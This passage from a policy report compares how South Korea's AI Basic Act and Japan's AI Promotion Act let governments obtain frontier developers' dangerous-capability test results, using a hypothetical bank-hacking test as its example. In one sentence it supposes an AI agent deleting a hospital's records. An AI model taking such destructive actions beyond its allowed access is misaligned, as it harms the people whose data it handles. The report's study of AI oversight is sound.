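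It's also unclear whether MSIT can order a developer to suspend a service or only to stop breaking the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum describes orders to halt and correct the practices that break the Act. On that description, MSIT would order a developer that hadn't submitted its results to do so, and the model would stay on sale. Cooley says MSIT can suspend a service that threatens safety, which would worry a developer far more than the fine. Yet a developer that defied such an order would still face a fine of at most 30 million won.

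### The grace period

MSIT announced in November 2025 that it would impose no fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. It later extended this grace period to investigations. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) says that the grace period also covers corrective orders, while Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* warns companies that MSIT can still issue them. Both can be right, because the grace period is a promise about how MSIT will use its powers, which remain in the Act.

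BSA had wanted the duties themselves suspended, because companies would otherwise have to comply from the first day and cooperate with any investigation, putting their secrets and reputations at some risk. MSIT refused, according to Yoo.

The exceptions are for serious harm. Shin & Kim mention loss of life and human rights violations, and Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* adds damage to the nation. All of these are harms that have already occurred. If MSIT learned during 2026 that a developer had hidden the bank test, it would follow its policy and take no action until someone used the model to hurt people.

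The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. In December 2026, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it, as 김시소 (2026) reported in *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"*. The federation argues that fines would cause confusion while the detailed standards are unsettled, and small companies and startups also say they aren't ready. The government had not announced a decision.

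The federation's argument is reasonable for the duty to inform users, because many companies are still confused by that duty and MSIT can fine them immediately for breaching it. The argument is weaker for Article 32. The notice with the details is unfinished, but MSIT must order a developer to do something specific before it can fine the developer under that article. MSIT could extend the grace period for fines but resume investigations of covered AI in January. This would affect few companies, and the ministry could start asking for records before anyone had been hurt.

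### Who needs a domestic agent

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in South Korea. Under Article 36, a foreign AI business operator with no address or office in the country must appoint a domestic agent and report the appointment to MSIT if it meets any one of these criteria in the final decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year (about $662 million, by the International Trade Administration's conversion)
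- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year (about $6.6 million)
- an average of more than a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for ignoring one of MSIT's orders

BSA objects that some of the revenue criteria count worldwide sales. A company with 2 trillion won of revenue and 500 users in South Korea would need an agent, which seems excessive for a firm that barely operates there. The criteria can also miss companies that matter much more. For example, a new developer with little revenue could release its first model in February 2027 and have three million daily users in South Korea by April. It would not need an agent until 2028, because the user count comes from the end of the previous year. A developer that lets people download its model for free might never need one, as it may have little revenue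 and no way of counting its users.

Shin & Kim confirm that an agent's tasks include submitting the Article 32 results. The agent also asks MSIT to confirm whether a product is high-impact AI and, if it is, supports the measures that follow. The listed tasks don't include incident reports, although a developer might well send them through the agent too. A developer too small to need an agent must still submit results if Article 32 covers its AI.

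The law firm Cooley calls the agent legally responsible for responding to the government's questions and safety reports, while BSA, an industry group, wants MSIT to confirm that an agent is only a point of contact. BSA cites Article 36(3), which treats an agent's violation as the developer's own. That rule is sensible because only the developer can decide to release the result of a hacking test.

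This arrangement has already failed under South Korea's privacy law. Foreign companies appointed unrelated third parties as agents, which one lawmaker called "formal" compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Since April 2025, the privacy law has required foreign companies with a business unit in South Korea to appoint that unit as their agent and supervise it properly. Published summaries of Article 36 include no similar rule, so an AI developer could perhaps appoint a small law office that forwards letters and has never seen the developer's test reports.

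There seems to be no public list of the foreign developers that have appointed an agent. Such a list would leave out some of the most important companies, because a developer with its own office in South Korea doesn't need an agent. MSIT should already have the names, and publishing them would let customers and journalists see which developers were missing.

### How much pressure South Korea can apply

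A fine of 30 million won will not deter a frontier developer. A company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, just enough to need an agent, takes in that amount about every 16 minutes. Inspections also have limited reach, because South Korean officials can't enter a laboratory in California without permission. BSA rightly complains that the power to inspect affects companies with data centres, research laboratories and offices in South Korea much more than developers that run everything from abroad.

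The more serious threat is exclusion from the market, which South Korea has used at least once. In February 2025, its privacy regulator announced a temporary halt to new downloads of the app from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. This shows that the government can act quickly against a foreign AI product, though it did so under a law other than the AI Basic Act. The case was also fairly easy, because DeepSeek's customers in South Korea could switch to other chatbots and the halt didn't affect people who already had the app.

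Excluding a leading American model would be much harder. Its developer would lose only one medium-sized market, but South Korean companies that had built products on the model would immediately lose access to it, and many of them would probably side with the developer. If the developer thought the ministry asked for too much, it might also choose to leave South Korea or release its best models there months late. The United States government could treat an exclusion as a trade dispute.

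Still, a developer has good reason to comply with small demands. One that earns 100 billion won a year in South Korea would be foolish to leave the market to avoid spending 1 billion on preparing its Article 32 results, whatever the size of the fine. But it might refuse if the results would reveal something that could delay a worldwide release worth trillions of won. South Korea can therefore probably get routine reports from foreign developers, but it has little power to make one disclose a finding it badly wants to keep secret.

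MSIT could improve its chances of getting information by asking foreign developers for documents they already prepare for the European Union or California. Sending the ministry a copy would take almost no extra work, and developers would find it hard to explain a refusal to their customers.

### The Korean AISI's powers and budget

No published account of Article 12 describes a power for the Korean AISI to test a model without its developer's consent. The power to investigate belongs to the minister, who could ask the institute's experts to help but would still need a suspected breach before investigating.

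The institute can buy access to a model already on the market like any other customer, subject to the developer's terms of use, so it doesn't need special permission. But it would be testing the model with its safeguards on. If a model succeeds in 70% of attempts to take over a bank's network when unfiltered, and a filter blocks 99% of such requests, testers would see about one success in every 143 attempts. After 20 attempts they would most likely have seen none, and might conclude that the model couldn't do it. The institute depends on the developer's cooperation to learn what the model can do without the filter, or to test it before release.

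It also depends on money. 박종진 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported figures that 이주희, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained from MSIT on the government's budget proposal for 2027:

| Item in MSIT's proposed 2027 budget | Won | Share of MSIT's budget | Growth on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance and infrastructure | 6.149 trillion | 65.2% | 116% |
| AI safety and trust | 27.4 billion | 0.3% | 36% |

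The first figure is 224 times the second, compared with 36 times in 2024. The ratio slightly overstates the neglect because computing hardware is expensive, and one project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Without it, the ratio is still about 84 to 1.

The amount for safety matters more than the ratio. It is about $18 million, which also has to pay for work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments, so only part can go to testing models for dangerous abilities. A team of skilled testers doesn't cost trillions of won, but the institute would have to compete with frontier developers for staff, and it can't easily check a developer's results if it can't afford anyone able to repeat the tests.

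### Defence and national security

Article 4(2) exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or security. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a presidential decree designates the systems that qualify. A hacking model built solely for the armed forces could therefore fall outside Articles 32 and 40, and its developer would not have to give MSIT its test results, even if they showed the model was dangerous. A general-purpose model doesn't become exempt just because the army is one of its customers.

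The defence ministry may learn about such a model as its buyer, but the officials who receive this information want the model to be good at hacking, and the Act doesn't oblige them to tell MSIT. The government plans separate defence legislation, which could require these officials to share findings that are also relevant to civilian safety. The 서울신문 report *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026) describes the plan as a way to fill gaps in the existing laws and doesn't mention such a requirement.

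### Bills to amend the Act

On 7 August 2026, 안 reported that two of the summer's nine amendment bills were open for public comment and that the other seven were with the National Assembly's science and ICT committee. There has been no report since then that any of them has passed. Several concern labels, training data or the protection of workers and children, but three would affect security. One is Kim Seong-won's bill on designating dangerous models. The other two are narrower:

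- Kim Hyun's bill of 25 June would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do, and manage the risks of connecting agents to outside systems.
- Chae Hyun-il's bill of 21 July would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before using AI, control its access to their systems and prevent leaks of public data.

Kim Hyun's bill could have prevented the accident in which an agent deletes a hospital's records, if the company had limited the agent to reading them. The government wouldn't learn anything about a model's abilities from that bill. Chae Hyun-il's bill might reveal some findings, but only about products that public bodies want to use.

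Business groups are pushing in the other direction. The Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes to the Act in October and objects that AI for a company's own staff faces the same rules as AI for customers, as 박동해 (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*. The objection is fair for an office assistant that summarises meetings. But exempting all internal AI would also exempt frontier models that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, and the Act may already leave those models out. Exempting only internal AI below the compute threshold would address the objection without exempting frontier models.

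There is also some interest in stronger rules. In September, 윤현성 (2026) reported in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* that calls from American technology companies to slow down frontier AI had drawn new attention to the Act. According to 조벼리, 하정우, the vice-chair of the Presidential Council, said in November that the Act should be at the centre of future AI legislation and that ministries should follow a common direction when changing their own laws. An amendment such as Kim Seong-won's fits that approach better than a separate law on dangerous models would.

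Of the three security bills, Kim Seong-won's could do the most to bring capability findings to the government, because it covers models regardless of how they are used. Its sponsors also want a cyber threat response system to protect critical infrastructure. But formally designating a model a danger to national security wouldn't by itself give MSIT the right to see the developer's tests. The Assembly would also need to add designated models to the list in Article 40, so that the minister could investigate them without suspecting a breach, and raise the maximum fine in Article 43. Otherwise, the developer of a designated model could refuse to cooperate and pay at most 30 million won.

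## What Japan's law lets the government ask for

Five of the 28 articles in Japan's AI Promotion Act affect what a developer might have to tell the government. In the text that Japanese Law Translation publishes in Japanese and English, almost every one of the five uses a different verb.

| Article | Who acts | What the article provides |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Research institutes | They are to endeavour to cooperate (努めるものとする) with government measures |
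| 7 | Utilization business operators | They must cooperate (協力しなければならない) with government measures |
| 13 | The state | It is to write guidelines in line with international norms |
| 16 | The state | It is to collect information, analyse cases of harm, and give guidance and advice |
| 25 | The AI Strategic Headquarters | It may request (求める) materials from public bodies, and may ask (依頼する) anyone else for cooperation |

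The Act does not require developers to file reports and has no penalties. It sets no compute threshold, triggering event or deadline for reporting, and does not list what to report. It also gives officials no right to enter offices or inspect files. A developer whose model broke into a replica of a bank's network during a test could choose not to report it without breaking the law.

### What the state may look into

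Under Article 16, the state collects information on trends in AI research and use in Japan and abroad, and analyses cases in which AI has infringed citizens' rights. It can also do other research that helps to promote AI.

The law provides for analyzing cases only after harm has occurred. The Japanese text refers to cases where an infringement has occurred (生じた), which is clearer than the English "are infringed". The Cabinet Office read it the same way in *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), its notes on the draft for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to the Diet. The notes describe investigating crimes, leaks of personal information and copyright infringements after they happen.

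An earlier plan may have been broader than the law the Diet passed. On 20 January 2025, officials told the news agency Jiji that the government would be able to investigate cases where criminals *might* misuse AI for cyberattacks or fraud (*悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り*, 2025). A model that could take over a bank's network would have fitted that description fairly well, but it doesn't fit the final wording.

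An official who wants to know about the bank test therefore has to rely on the power to collect information on trends, or on the catch-all for other research. The Cabinet Office's notes give questionnaires on how organisations develop and use AI as an example of collecting information on trends. An official could use one to ask whether a company's models can break into networks, but it would be a slow way to learn about a single test.

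Looking for AI's dangers can be defended as a way to promote AI. According to the notes, people in Japan use AI less because they are uneasy about it, and the country has to deal with their worries if it wants them to use it more. This is a good answer if a company objects that the catch-all covers only research that promotes AI, and that looking for dangers does the opposite.

Article 13 lets the government make the same request of every developer at once by issuing guidelines. These are meant to follow norms that include the principles and code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries set up under Japan's leadership in 2023. The Cabinet Office saw no problem in using non-binding guidelines to implement these norms, because the norms don't require governments to enforce them. For example, a guideline could ask developers to report dangerous abilities within a week,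 but a developer could lawfully ignore it.

### Who has to cooperate

The duty in Article 7 falls on utilization business operators, which include anyone who intends to develop or provide a product or service that uses AI, or to use AI in their business. This covers both a frontier developer and a restaurant planning to take bookings with a chatbot.

The word "intends" (しようとする) extends the duty to businesses that are about to start using AI. According to the Cabinet Office's notes, the drafters saw no need to separate them from businesses already using it. A developer testing a model for release next spring already intends to provide a product, so the duty applies during testing. In South Korea, by contrast, a developer may fall outside the AI Basic Act until it offers the model to someone.

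Article 6 requires universities and other institutes that research and develop AI only to endeavour to cooperate. A company laboratory that never plans to sell anything could probably claim this weaker duty. A frontier developer would find this harder, because it is also a business that intends to provide products, and nothing in the text prevents an organisation from belonging to both groups.

### "Must cooperate" without a sanction

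The Legislation Bureau noticed the strong verb in Article 7 and asked the Cabinet Office to explain it. The Cabinet Office replied in *ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025) that AI can make crime, leaks and copyright infringement easier, and that businesses expect to profit from it despite these dangers, so they may have a responsibility to cooperate with measures that keep its use proper. Its earlier notes from the same month had given a milder reason, which was that businesses link research and society. The later reason is better for an official asking about safety because it connects the duty to the dangers of AI.

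Even so, Article 7 is about cooperating with "measures" (施策), a word that normally means policies or programmes. An official can argue that collecting information under Article 16 is a measure and that a letter asking for test results is part of it. A company can answer that it cooperates with the policy by filling in surveys and attending meetings, and that the Act doesn't oblige it to hand over any document an official requests. Both readings are defensible, and a court may never have to choose between them, because the government has no order to enforce and no fine to collect.

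The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 is the general law on administrative guidance. Under it, officials must rely on voluntary cooperation and may not treat anyone badly for declining.

However, Article 3 of that law exempts guidance whose direct purpose is to collect information. The law therefore expressly protects a developer from retaliation if it rejects an official's advice to delay a release, but probably not if it refuses a request for the results of the bank test. The developer may still refuse the request, because officials can't compel anyone without a statute that lets them, and the AI Promotion Act doesn't. But if a ministry later retaliated, the developer would have to rely on more general principles, such as equal treatment.

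The word "must" has some practical weight, because a company that promises its investors to obey the law everywhere will find it awkward to refuse the Japanese government something a statute requires. Its lawyers may advise it to send at least a partial answer. The wording has the most effect on careful companies with a reputation in Japan, which are also the companies most likely to have answered anyway.

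### Asking for a developer's test results

Suppose that in December 2026 a Japanese official hears a rumour about the bank test and wants the results.

The official first needs a legal basis. Article 16 is the natural choice, with a reminder of Article 7. The alternative is Article 25(2), under which the AI Strategic Headquarters may ask private parties for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary". This clause is close to standard wording, though it sounds weightier than Article 16. According to the Cabinet Office's notes, its purpose is to hear from outside experts when public bodies can't supply enough, and laws on intellectual property and ocean policy have the same clause. Unlike Article 25(1), which covers public bodies, Article 25(2) doesn't mention submitting materials.

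It is less obvious who should sign the letter, because Article 16 gives the task to "the state" (国) without naming a minister. The Cabinet Office handles the headquarters' affairs and has an AI policy office, but its notes describe part of its role as promoting other ministries' measures rather than carrying out its own. The safest option would probably be a joint letter from the Cabinet Office and a ministry that already deals with the company, such as the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. A request under Article 25(2) would go out in the name of the headquarters, which the Prime Minister chairs.

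The reply to a general question about safety measures could leave out the bank test, so the official's letter should ask for the model's success rate, the tools it had and the previous model's result. The official can set a date for the reply, though missing it has no legal consequence.

The developer can then send everything, send a summary, give only the outcome without the method, ask for more time or decline. The AI Promotion Act has no penalty for a misleading answer either, and an official who receives "our testing found no unacceptable risk" has no power to check it.

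Japan's law on access to government information lets an agency withhold information that a business gave it voluntarily, at the agency's request, and on the reasonable condition that it be kept secret. A developer worried about leaks should therefore state that condition in writing before sending the results.

If the results look alarming, the state can give the developer guidance and advice, for instance to strengthen its filter or warn Japanese banks. It can also warn the banks itself. If the developer refuses to share the results, the official can write again, ask a more senior person to call, or try to get the information elsewhere.

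Article 25(1) might help with that last option, because it lets the headquarters request materials from the heads of public agencies. The notes give the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which includes the Japanese AISI, as an example. If the developer had already shared its results with the AISI, the headquarters could ask the agency for them, although a confidentiality agreement with the developer might prevent the agency from sharing them.

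### Can the government publish a company's name?

Japan's Act doesn't mention publishing the names of companies that don't cooperate, though law-firm summaries often state that the government can do this. The closest wording is in Article 16, which lets the state provide information to businesses and "other people" and take "other necessary measures".

The claim seems to come from the plan that Jiji reported in January 2025. Officials wanted to investigate malicious cases that existing laws couldn't deal with, advise the business concerned, and then be able to publish its name so that users could protect themselves. Jiji's report describes naming businesses for doing harm but doesn't mention naming them for ignoring a letter.

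That same month, the Cabinet Office's notes explained what would follow an investigation under Article 16. They mention warnings about cases that could infringe people's rights, new policies to promote AI and changes to existing systems, but not the publication of names. The government's one-page outline may also have misled English readers. It lists "guidance, advice and announcement", but instead of "announcement" the Japanese version, which the Cabinet Office reprinted in *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), has 情報提供, the ordinary phrase for providing information.

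If fraudsters were using a voice-cloning app to rob pensioners, a public warning would be useless unless it named the app. Article 16 probably allows the government to do so.

The government's power to name a company as punishment for not responding is much more doubtful. When the Diet wants to allow this sanction, it usually writes it into the law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act, for example, lets the labour minister announce publicly that an employer has ignored a recommendation. Officials also have reason to be careful, because growers won damages from the state after the health ministry announced in 1996 that radish sprouts might have caused a mass food poisoning.

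In the bank test, nobody has been harmed and the official doesn't yet know whether the rumour is true. Naming a developer in a press release for declining to answer would be risky for the government and might be unfair to a developer with nothing to hide. The possibility of being named may still make some companies more cooperative, since few would want a court to rule on what "other necessary measures" means.

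### Developers with no office or product in Japan

Article 7 has no territorial limit. It doesn't require an office, a minimum number of users or any revenue in Japan. The Act has no equivalent of South Korea's domestic agent and, unlike Japan's privacy law, no clause extending it to conduct abroad.

Article 7 plainly covers a foreign developer with a Tokyo office. It probably also covers one that only sells to Japanese customers over the internet, because that developer provides a service in Japan and the drafters knew that AI products cross borders. Article 7 is best read as not covering a developer with neither an office nor a product in Japan. Such a developer fits the literal definition, but it would be strange for the Diet to impose a duty on every company in the world that plans to use AI.

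This matters less than it would under a law with penalties. Article 16 expressly includes trends abroad, and Article 25(2) lets the headquarters make requests of anyone. An official in Tokyo can therefore write to a laboratory in California that has never sold anything in Japan. The laboratory can ignore the request, and in practice a developer with ten million Japanese users can too.

A Japanese company that builds a product on the foreign model is easier for the government to reach, and Article 7 certainly covers it. But it would rarely have the original developer's hacking tests, so even if it cooperated fully, it might have nothing useful to send.

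### Why the law has no penalties

The Japanese government was more worried about too little AI than too much. Its outline of the bill, *AI法案 概要*, lists private AI investment in 2023 at about $67.2 billion in the United States and $0.7 billion in Japan, which ranked twelfth. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

The same outline includes figures that could support a much stricter law. Only 13% of people in Japan thought that existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the United States, Germany or China. The government treated this unease mainly as an obstacle to adoption. The Cabinet Office's notes cite a poll from spring 2024 in which about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than anxious, while about 70% of those who hadn't were more anxious than hopeful. On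 this view, experience with AI and good information would ease much of the public's concern.

The government also thought that other laws already covered most of the harm. For example, police can arrest someone who uses AI for fraud under existing fraud law. The new Act was meant to supplement the criminal code and the laws for particular industries. Its drafters modeled it on a 2014 law that promotes medical research, which helps explain why its provisions on information are so thin.

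This reasoning is fairly good for fraud but weak for capability findings. The criminal code applies once somebody has committed or attempted a crime, so the government can't rely on it to learn that a model capable of attacking banks will go on sale next month.

The drafters knew that foreign companies held important information. In their notes on Article 11, they complain that large American technology companies dominate basic AI research and keep it secret, and they propose that Japan fund more research of its own. The Diet responded similarly. On 24 April 2025, the House of Representatives' Cabinet Committee attached a resolution to the bill in which it observed that most generative AI services used in Japan are foreign and called for domestic services based on Japanese-language models. More Japanese research might help officials understand a hacking test, but it wouldn't give them access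 to one from a company in California.

Public consultation probably had little effect on the law's basic design. The expert panels whose work led to the law received 4,557 comments on their draft report between 27 December 2024 and 23 January 2025, according to *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). Individuals sent 93% of them. But on 20 January, three days before the consultation closed, the Cabinet Office was already answering the Legislation Bureau's questions about the bill's wording, and officials told Jiji that the bill would contain no penalties. The Cabinet approved it on 28 February, according to *AI新法を読み解く* by the lawyer Fukuoka (2025).

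A better argument than any of these for a law without penalties is that a developer may speak more frankly if nothing it admits can lead to a fine. Its safety team could describe the bank test to a Japanese official over lunch, weeks before its lawyers would have approved a formal filing. Japan can't easily punish a foreign developer anyway, so early, informal information might be worth more to it than a late report written to satisfy a statute.

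But this depends on the developer wanting to talk. A company about to release a profitable model has a strong reason to mention the test only afterwards, or not at all, if it fears that officials will ask it to wait. A rival that is open about its own results may lose time, and may lose customers to the less open company. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) criticises the Act for leaving companies to their own judgement, with no consequences for ignoring official advice.

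### The review clause and the plan to add penalties

Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working and to take any measures it finds necessary. In doing so, the government must take account of international trends and social and economic changes. The English translation describes the review as covering "the extent to which this Act is in effect", which is misleading because the Japanese phrase 施行の状況 refers to how the Act is operating.

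Unlike many Japanese laws, which call for a review after three or five years, this one sets no date, so the government can start a review whenever it likes or put it off. The Cabinet Office's notes had described a narrower clause, which would have applied when a new risk emerged or seemed likely to. Under the enacted version, the government can reconsider the law without showing that AI has become more dangerous.

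It has moved quickly. The whole Act came into force on 1 September 2025, and little more than fourteen months later a Cabinet Office working group was drafting a replacement for its voluntary approach:

- On 11 November 2026, the group discussed a safety duty for businesses whose AI is above a certain level of performance. Reports to the state, recommendations and orders with penalties would back it up, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).
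- On 18 November, it proposed applying the duty to providers of high-performance AI that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) adds that foreign businesses would be covered, and that penalties would apply only to those that fail to report or disobey an order.
- On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties, as reported in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

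Faisal puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen (about $628,000), roughly thirty times the South Korean maximum. Individuals could face up to a year in prison, and officials could inspect companies whose safety measures were inadequate. The rules would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

The bill would fill most of the gaps in the present Act. It would add a threshold based on performance rather than compute, which could cover a small model that is very good at hacking. But someone has to measure the performance first, and that will usually be the developer.

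It is less clear that the bill would require developers to report capability findings. The working group's outline refers to reports to the state without limiting them to accidents. But IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), relaying the news agency Kyodo, describes a duty to report major incidents. If that is all the final bill requires, a developer could run the bank test, see the model succeed 14 times out of 20 and have no duty to report the result. The drafters could avoid this by also requiring developers to report test results that show a serious new ability.

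## How Japan has gathered information in practice

The Japanese government started using Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act within months of its taking effect, before the AI Strategic Headquarters existed. Its known inquiries have concerned sexual deepfakes, hiring software and copyright, and all except the hiring inquiry dealt with harms that were already public. Most of what it learns about the abilities of frontier models comes from what developers choose to publish.

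### Requests to companies

Cabinet Office slides from September 2025 describe two early studies under Article 16. In one, officials looked at about 50 web apps that reputedly made sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could, because cloud providers had cut off or warned the rest. They also found more than 10,000 downloadable programs for making images and videos. Some could produce deepfakes, and a secondary-school pupil could install them by following online guides. Officials could learn most of this from the apps, without asking their makers.

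The other study covered AI in hiring and staff appraisal. Officials interviewed several leading developers and several employers. The developers described their measures for fairness and transparency, and the employers said that a person made the final decision. The Cabinet Office found no major problem but suspected that less care had gone into some newer interview systems. A common weakness of voluntary inquiries is that the companies most willing to talk are probably the careful ones.

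The same slides list developers' measures to improve safety among the subjects that Article 16 studies can cover. An official could cite that interpretation to justify asking about the bank test, though neither study relied on it.

The best-known request went to OpenAI, which released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Users soon made clips in the style of famous anime. On 6 October, the Cabinet Office asked the company to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). The Cabinet Office was asking OpenAI to change a product rather than to supply information.

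Neowin's *"Stop ripping off manga and anime," Japan's government warns OpenAI* reports that Akihisa Shiozaki, then a senior official of the ruling party, wanted the government to use Article 16 if nothing improved. He proposed asking for Sora 2's basic specifications, filtering measures and record of deleting material. This suggests that the first request did not rely on Article 16. OpenAI had not replied publicly when heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* appeared, and whether it replied privately isn't clear.

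In January 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office asked X for immediate improvements to Grok, a chatbot that users had used to make sexualised images of real people. Officials also sent written questions about how X prevented violations of privacy and likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). On 16 January the responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, said that X had not responded and that the government would consider every option, including legal measures, as Reuters reported in *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

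| When | Who | What officials wanted | Legal basis | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2025 | Makers and users of hiring AI | How the systems work and stay fair | Article 16 | Several companies gave interviews |
| 6 October 2025 | OpenAI | Measures against copyright infringement by Sora 2 | Apparently none; Article 16 was a possible next step | No public reply in the first days |
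| January 2026 | X | Improvements to Grok, and answers about its safeguards | Unclear; Article 16 would fit the questions | None by 16 January |
| By November 2026 | Unnamed companies | Not public | Article 16 | Some did not cooperate |

The last row comes from the Cabinet Office working group that is reviewing the Act. According to 日本時事新聞, the group acknowledged in its outline of 18 November 2026 that some businesses had not cooperated with studies under Article 16, but it didn't identify the businesses or the studies. The group gave this lack of cooperation as one reason for binding rules.

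None of the requests whose subject is known concerned a dangerous ability that had not yet caused harm. Anyone with an account could see what Sora 2 and Grok could do. Officials may have asked developers privately about hacking or weapons, which would leave little public trace. But the working group noticed the same limit. According to 日本時事新聞, one opinion at its first meeting on 28 October was that Article 16 presupposes an infringement that has already occurred, which leaves open whether the state can ask for a report when harm is only likely. Another was that voluntary collection works in some areas but not others, and that some disclosure may now need a binding rule.

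In the European Union, by comparison, the AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Within a month it had reportedly sent them more than 30 requests for information, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Japanese officials could request the same information, but developers would answer the AI Office first because it can fine them.

### The Basic Plan and the guidelines

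The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted its guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December 2025, and the Cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan four days later. The guidelines address companies, while the plan mainly assigns work to ministries.

Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* lists five principles in the guidelines: sound governance of AI, transparency, adequate safety, continuity of business, and attention to the people and organisations behind the data. Transparency is meant to build trust with stakeholders, who would include customers and the public. Chambers doesn't mention any reporting to the government, and the guidelines aren't binding. A developer could probably satisfy the transparency principle by telling customers that its model carries some cyber risk, without mentioning that the model had broken into a replica of a bank's network.

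Chambers also notes that Diet discussions clarified that the Act should apply to foreign companies, which fits the approaches to OpenAI and X.

The first plan lasted about half a year. Prime Minister Takaichi had asked for a fuller version by the summer, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026, and the draft revision in June had powerful new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, as Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, the Cabinet Office promises to:

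- carry out Article 16 studies in a more agile way
- keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act itself
- collect information on incidents, technical trends and model evaluations at the AI Strategic Headquarters, so that ministries can check their own rules against it
- cooperate more closely with foreign governments and AI developers on cybersecurity

The third promise could help government bodies share a finding once one of them has it. If the Japanese AISI learned that a model could attack banks, the headquarters could pass this on to the financial regulator. But the plan doesn't require developers to report such a finding to the Japanese AISI.

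### The code of principles for generative AI

On 25 August 2026 the Cabinet Office adopted a code of principles for companies that develop generative AI or provide it to users. The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026) reported that the code covers overseas companies that serve Japan. Under its "comply or explain" approach, a company either follows each principle or gives its reasons for not following it. The drafters took this approach from corporate governance and also looked at the EU's AI Act, according to the Cabinet Office's draft *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*.

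According to Simmons & Simmons, a company that chooses to comply with the code should announce this and notify the government. It should then publish information about the model's design, training process and data, and update it every year. The company therefore tells the government that it follows the code, but publishes the details instead of reporting them to the government.

The code exists mainly to protect intellectual property, so it is most useful to artists and publishers who want to know whether a company trained on their work. It exempts trade secrets and information about safety and security. The result of a hacking test is safety information, so a developer could follow every principle in the code without disclosing it.

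The exemption makes sense for a public document, but less so as a reason to tell the government nothing. The Cabinet Office could have asked companies to include a short confidential annex on dangerous abilities with the notice of compliance they already have to send.

### Reports under the Hiroshima AI Process

The Hiroshima AI Process has the only voluntary questionnaire in this group that directly covers how developers look for dangers. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework in which developers describe how they apply the process's code of conduct.

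Any organisation that develops advanced AI can file a report. About twenty did so in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several large Japanese firms. The OECD publishes the answers on its website, and participants are supposed to update them each year. A company that never files, or stops filing, faces no penalty.

The most relevant of the questionnaire's seven sections covers identifying and evaluating risks. Organisations are asked how they classify risks, how they find and assess them over the life of a system, and how they test a system, for instance by red-teaming, before moving it beyond development. The code of conduct lists offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the dangers that deserve attention, so developers have good reason to discuss them in their answers.

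But the questions are about an organisation's methods, not a particular model's results, so a developer could answer all of them truthfully without mentioning the bank test.

The yearly cycle is also slow. If the developer filed its report on 15 April 2027 and ran the bank test on 20 April, it would have no reason to revise its answers until the spring of 2028. Because the answers are public, a developer will probably leave out anything that might help an attacker or embarrass the company. Governments could ask for much more in a confidential version.

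The framework has some value for an official in Tokyo. If a developer states publicly that it tests for hacking ability before release, the official knows that results exist and can ask for them specifically. It would also be awkward for the developer to claim later that it had never run such tests.

### The Japanese AISI

The Japanese AISI would be the most natural recipient of a confidential test result, but it has no founding statute. It describes itself as a "virtual organisation" of 12 ministries and agencies and five research bodies. Its secretariat is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency and takes direction from the Cabinet Office and other ministries.

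In its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025*, published on 31 March 2026, the institute counts about 30 staff, including part-timers, compared with about 60 at the American institute and 200 at the British one. The first Basic Plan called for roughly doubling the Japanese institute's staff immediately. The institute says that limits on public-sector pay make experts hard to recruit, and that it is hard to act quickly because its many partner bodies each have their own rules for handling information. The second problem could matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to share a secret.

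Most of the year's work consisted of helping other people to test AI:

- The institute maintains guides on what to evaluate and how to carry out red-teaming.
- In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool with sample data, and about ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements.
- In January 2026 it published an approach to handling AI incidents, which assumes that some will happen and concentrates on detecting them early.
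- It took part in joint testing exercises with other countries' institutes and in a red-teaming competition in Singapore.

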